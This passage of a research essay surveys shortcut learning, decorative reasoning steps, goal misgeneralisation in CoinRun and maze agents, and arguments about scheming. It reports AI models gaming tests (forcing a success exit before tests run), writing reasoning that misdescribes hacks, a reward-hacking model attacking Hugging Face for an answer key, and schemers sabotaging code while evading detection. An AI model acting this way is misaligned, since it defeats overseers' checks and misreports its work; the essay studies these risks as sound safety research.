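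The same work found a shortcut in how the model chose its steps. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on these problems compute only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence of planning. But every training question asked for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations, so a model could compute its way there without considering the question. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity that the original question asked for. The model had therefore partly learned the shortcut, but more than 90% of its correct solutions still contained only the steps that the new question needed.

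### Removing and changing steps

Studies of large models usually change the reasoning after training. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step affects the answer. They altered the numbers in one step slightly, told the model to answer at once, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the step is necessary, and again with the numbers in the earlier steps altered, which tests whether the step can support the answer by itself. The score for a step is

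½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

They call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, an average change of half a percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

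Some of the decorative steps looked like careful checking. After the researchers altered the earlier steps, a model might make a correct check, then fail to use it and give the wrong answer. When the researchers changed the model's activations while it read such a check, it recovered the right answer in up to about half of these cases.

They also trained a smaller model on shortened reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while the average length of its reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens. (This is a reduction of one third, not the 66% the paper reports.) At least some of the removed text was therefore unnecessary even for producing new solutions.

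However, the score can miss useful steps because the model has to answer straight after the step being tested, before any later steps can build on it. "Let x be the speed of the river" hardly changes an immediate guess, but the rest of the solution may depend on it. The figures of 30% to 60% are therefore better read as the share of steps with little direct effect on the answer than as the share the model could have skipped.

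Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this problem by letting the model finish. They had small Qwen3 models write solutions to mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to estimate the probability of reaching the same final answer. They count a step as consequential if it changes that probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution, the model wrote that it might have misread the problem, which did not change the probability. Later it wrote that it might have put a point in the wrong place, then found a sign error, and the probability of its final answer rose from 52% to 94%.

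Consequential steps were rare, but the other steps may still have been useful, because the method measures how much a step changes the model's chance of success more than whether the model needs the step. If a model always tracked the delivery van correctly in writing, its chance of success would be 100% before the first town and after every town. No step would then count as consequential, even though the model might fail completely without writing the steps down.

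The same problem affects another of Du and colleagues' conclusions. Larger models, and models with a thinking mode switched on, did better mainly because more of their solutions were likely to succeed from the first step. Du and colleagues describe these cases as effectively solved before the response begins, but they measured the chance of success by letting the model write the rest of its solution. A high chance at the start may mean that the model already has the answer, or that it can reliably work it out in writing.

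### Harder problems

The strongest reply to these findings is that a model can ignore its written reasoning only when it can answer without it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered written reasoning in 28,584 cases and had models continue from it. The models still reached the right answer on easy questions, but on hard ones they followed the altered reasoning even when it was wrong. Within MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the size of the effect varied sevenfold between subjects. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model explained, and the type of alteration for 0.8%. In one model, extra training for reasoning partly offset the effect of difficulty.

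*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a similar difference in when the answer becomes available. On MMLU questions, probes could read a model's final answer from its activations near the start of its reasoning, long before the text revealed it. The model also gave that answer if the researchers made it stop early. On GPQA-D, a set of difficult science questions, both methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the model wrote. The early-stopping result is more useful because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

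Du's results also vary with problem difficulty. Nearly all solutions to problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, contained at least one consequential step. Fewer solutions to GSM8K and MATH500 problems did. Those problems are easier and more likely to have been in the models' training data.

Tests that remove the written reasoning entirely give the clearest evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, solved about twice as many of Greenblatt's less familiar competition problems with written reasoning as without it. On the problems that account for the difference, its answers must have depended on the writing in some way. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra tokens regardless of their content, but the arithmetic experiments suggest that content also matters on long problems.

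Which problems count as hard depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra solves about twice as many competition mathematics problems without written reasoning as GPT-5.5 does, so it can solve many problems in a single forward pass that GPT-5.5 had to work out in writing. If Astra still writes out steps for those problems, a reader can't assume that its answers depend on the steps.

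## How shortcuts relate to goals that generalise wrongly

Scoring only a network's outputs does not determine how the network reaches them. If the network is an agent (it takes actions, as a video game player does), scoring also does not determine what goal it pursues. An agent can be good at finding its way and still head for the wrong place, which is an example of goal misgeneralisation.

### Running past the coin

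The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, in the 100,000 automatically generated training levels. In the test, the researchers put it at a random place that the agent could reach.

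The trained agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It still got past the obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skills.

This failure would be hard to notice from the agent's score alone, because many coins lie on its path. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and the rerun suggests that it may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

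Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and raising the percentage reduced it further. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55% of the time, running right would fail on only about 0.9% of all training levels. The classifiers with banded inputs kept using the easy cue even when it had more exceptions than this. CoinRun may differ because the coin is easy to see and there are too many levels to memorise.

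In a maze game, the wrong aim was more persistent. The agent, a mouse, trained with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When training instead put the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Going to the corner still brings the mouse close to cheese that is nearby, so training on these mazes probably does little to discourage it.

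*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough to correct a wrong aim. If the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels, ignoring it lowers the average reward by at most 1%, so training that stops slightly short of the best average can leave the wrong aim in place. The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst regret, where regret is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. An agent that misses the coin has maximum regret on the unusual levels, however rare they are, so minimising the worst regret requires it to get the coin there too. The paper proves a version of this argument. In its experiments with small grid worlds, training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralisation, while regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always find the ideal policy.

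An agent's aim can be hard to identify. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted both "run right" and "run to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The part of the system that chooses actions had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, but the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to associate reward with the wall. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and a coin made no clear difference to them.

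Both of these agents failed in settings that the researchers had altered to cause the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that nobody had designed. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training it often had a partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers paired it with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

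When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck. Getting stuck usually carries no penalty in this game, so the agent did more harm with its skills intact than without them. Shah and colleagues add that they designed many of their other examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so these examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Procedure and aim

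A shortcut can affect how an agent gets somewhere, where it is going, or both. The maze game shows that the two can vary independently. The program that generates its mazes produces no loops, so a mouse can reach the cheese either by planning a route or by following the right-hand wall. The cheese is always in the corner during training, so the mouse could be aiming for either the cheese or the corner. All four combinations of method and goal reach the cheese in every training maze, but they differ once the cheese moves or the mazes have loops.

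| | Aims for the cheese | Aims for the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Plans a route | Finds the cheese in both cases | Reaches the corner in both cases, but misses cheese that has moved |
| Follows the right-hand wall | Finds cheese that has moved, but may circle for ever if there are loops | Misses cheese that has moved, and may not reach even the corner if there are loops |

Langosco and colleagues tested the mouse's goal by moving the cheese. Their result doesn't show whether the mouse planned its route. Testing that would require mazes with loops.

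Replacing a shortcut with reasoning can worsen the effects of a goal that generalises wrongly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, a better model of the world helps the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, if a mouse that aimed for the corner switched from following walls to planning, it would reach the corner more efficiently and in more kinds of maze, even when the cheese was elsewhere.

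Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with wrong aims in networks that contain inner search. But none of the agents in these experiments needs to search to pursue a wrong aim, so evidence that training avoids inner search wouldn't rule out goal misgeneralisation.

### When the reward pays for it

In CoinRun the reward was what the designers wanted, and running past the coin earned nothing. In reward hacking, the unintended behaviour earns a high reward because the reward is flawed. For example, a model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests can solve the problem, or it can make the program exit with a success signal before the tests run. Moving the coin during training corrected the CoinRun agent, but training on more programming problems with the same flawed tests would only reinforce the hack.

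*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can occur together. It isn't always clear which one has occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's ratings, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If hardly any training questions were harmful, the model may have learned to be informative in general, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But if the raters preferred informative answers even to harmful questions, the training rewarded this behaviour. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were quite noisy.

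Reward hacking is weak evidence about inductive bias, since a hack often scores better than an honest attempt. Training similarly rewarded the classifier for relying on doctors' ink marks. But the timing of a hack can be informative. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, two models started to cheat when their success at the real task stopped improving, and two others started when it fell. So at least the first two seem to have made progress on the real task before they took the shortcut. The cheating carried over to harder programming problems, though at lower rates.

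### What hacking teaches a model

A model that learns to hack may pick up only a particular trick, or it may learn to pursue a high score by any means. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on more than a thousand examples of hacks in harmless tasks, such as writing poetry and coding simple functions. They report that the models then found new hacks and that some also became misaligned in other ways. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that training on hacks that did minor harm led to many more hacks on tasks where the harm was serious.

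These models learned from examples of hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used reinforcement learning instead. They tested whether an earlier Anthropic result, in which models that learned to hack programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, would hold for open models. They told four models how to fool the programming tests but asked them not to. The reward for passing the tests was four times the reward for using the right format. All four models learned to hack under most training settings.

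Misbehaviour beyond the hacks was much less consistent. An Olmo model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned responses 4.0% of the time on average across several tests, and 18% of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague. Most models behaved worse on at least some tests than copies trained with the hacks disabled, but the largest hardly changed. Models trained with a penalty for moving away from their original behaviour still hacked, but more of their written reasoning misleadingly described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

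The effect looks stronger in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, recent work at Anthropic. The researchers simulated several recent unauthorised cyberattacks, and Hacker-Opus, a model they had trained to reward hack, took part in all of them. In one simulation, it attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to get an answer key, after confirming that the target appeared real. The model never did this before that training. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. In its assessment of the real incidents, Anthropic says its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and that it couldn't identify a single cause.

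These experiments don't establish what aim, if any, the models learned. A general habit of looking for the easiest way to get a high score would explain much of the behaviour, even if the models had no plans beyond the current task.

### The reasoning that scheming takes

A scheming model behaves well in training in order to gain power later. It could behave identically to an honest model throughout training, so inductive bias would have to determine which of the two training produces. Because scheming takes reasoning that the training tasks don't need, a preference for less reasoning should make scheming less likely.

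Carlsmith (2023) examines this argument in detail in *Scheming AIs*. A schemer first has to work out that doing well in training will serve its long-term goal. It also has to keep checking whether it could now escape human control or take over. In the meantime, it might sabotage human efforts, for instance by putting hidden weaknesses into code, and would then have to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith thinks the first step may be easy for a capable model. Checking for opportunities is harder, especially if people set traps with fake ones. A model that waits too long gives people time to improve their safeguards, while one that puts too much effort into checking does worse at its training tasks. Sabotage takes the most extra reasoning, but a schemer doesn't have to sabotage anything.

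The main counterargument is that a schemer's goal can be very simple. Almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to do well in training, whereas an honest model needs the particular goal that its makers intended. Carlsmith roughly compares the computation a schemer uses for its extra reasoning with the parameters an honest model needs to represent its goal. Suppose a network performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input and needs at least ten of them to decide to play along before starting the task. That takes about 0.1% of its computation. Representing a concept such as honesty might take a million of a model's trillion parameters, or 0.0001%, which is a thousandth of the share taken by the extra reasoning.

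But one figure is a share of computation and the other is a share of parameters. Comparing them works only if training is about as sensitive to a small loss of computation as to a similar loss of parameters, which nobody has shown. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A model might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or remember its decision instead of making it again in every forward pass.

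His best guess is that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He gives this argument only modest weight, because both effects could easily be smaller than the effect of, for example, stopping training a little earlier. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard 2023 methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

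### Whether the path through training matters

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thinks scheming is the default outcome. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), he assumes that training is varied enough to correct mistakes like the CoinRun agent's, so a model can do well only if it fully understands what its makers want. The model might still not share their aim. He then considers two ways that training could work.

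If training is highly path-dependent, similar runs can produce very different models, and what a model learns early affects what it learns later. In this case, a model starts with rough aims, such as going right, and learns about the world at the same time. Turning a rough aim into the intended one takes many corrections, each of which improves the score less than the last. But once the model understands how its training works, turning the rough aim into a long-term goal is an easier way to improve the score. The model then has a reason to do whatever training rewards, and it can use planning abilities it already has.

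If training has low path dependence, similar runs converge on much the same solution, which depends on the data and on training's fixed biases. According to Hubinger, a bias towards solutions with short descriptions favours scheming, because a schemer's goal can be simple, while a bias towards solutions that need less computation at run time counts against it.

Hubinger doubts that the second preference will help much. Networks with barely enough parameters to fit their training data tend to generalise worst, so he expects developers to avoid them. But this evidence is about the number of parameters, which is a poor measure of running time. ALBERT, for example, has far fewer weights than BERT but doesn't perform fewer steps.

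Researchers have found evidence for both high and low path dependence in training. Hubinger cites copies of BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data as evidence for high path dependence, and the exact solutions that networks reach by grokking as evidence for low. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. Li, Guo and Andreas later found that the order of the training data can change the procedure a model learns, which supports high path dependence.

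The path-dependent argument also has to explain how the change of goal would begin. Gradient descent makes small changes, and a goal that extends only slightly further into the future may not give a model any reason to comply with training. If so, the first change wouldn't improve the score. This is the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised about search. The problem is less serious if the model can already plan, because then training doesn't have to build the whole chain of reasoning at once. A bias against multi-step reasoning might therefore slow the development of planning in general but offer little protection once a model can plan.

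### Counting schemers

People often present the argument from simple goals as a counting argument. A great many goals would lead a model to scheme, but only a few would make it honest, so training will probably produce a schemer. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers on others. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from those that fit would get only about one new problem in 20,000 right. Real networks do generalise, so training doesn't pick at random. They conclude that counting possible models gives no evidence about which one training will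 produce, and they put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Commenters on their post replied that a counting argument can give simpler possibilities more weight. Weighted this way, it no longer predicts that networks will fail to generalise. Suppose that a million goals lead to scheming for every one that leads to honesty, and that each extra bit in a program's description halves its chance of being selected. If scheming needed 20 extra bits of machinery, the two would be about equally likely, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The result therefore depends on both the number of possible goals and the size of the extra machinery, and nobody has measured that size. Hubinger says that the advantage of scheming could be anything from 10 bits, which might be easy to overcome, to 10,000.

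Belrose and Pope are therefore right that a count alone proves little, but their example doesn't show that training is biased against scheming. Learning to add correctly improves a network's score on similar new problems, whereas an honest model and a schemer would score the same on every problem in training. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), counting arguments hold only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Inductive bias could be such a reason, so the dispute depends on what training favours.

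One commenter pointed out that a CoinRun agent trained with 2% of the coins moved learned to go for the coin, though many strange rules would also have fitted those levels. This is slight evidence that training favours simple aims over arbitrary ones. But the agent had no information about its own training, so it couldn't have schemed.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a separate goal at all. Like Turner, they expect training to produce many heuristics that activate in particular situations, with "goal" as a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, it makes little sense to count the goals that training could insert into an otherwise unchanged planner. The CoinRun agent and its critic fit this view well because they had learned different substitutes for the coin. The view is less reassuring if more capable models develop general planning that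 they can apply to many goals.

### Less hidden planning, more mistakes

Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make it hard for them to implement the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming requires. The experiments on multi-step problems give this some support, since many small transformers failed to combine even two facts in a single pass.

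But the argument is weaker for today's models. GPT-6 Astra can often combine several facts without writing anything, and models can take many more steps when they reason in writing. Written planning is easier to detect if the text reflects what the model is doing, but it may not, as with the hacking models that wrote about honest attempts.

A bias towards shortcuts would be reassuring about scheming because training would tend not to build reasoning that doesn't improve the score. A network that only counts town names isn't working out how to deceive the dispatcher. But the same bias makes the network unreliable on unusual routes. Developers can correct this by training on harder and more varied routes until the network can succeed only by following the van. If they do the same across many tasks, they may get a model that reasons well in general, including about its own training.

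Shortcuts can also cause some of the harm that people fear from scheming. Suppose a model behaves well whenever a request looks like a safety test, because in training it lost reward for bad behaviour only on such requests. It could have learned a simple association, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run right. It would pass tests that resembled its training and misbehave in ordinary use, without reasoning about power.
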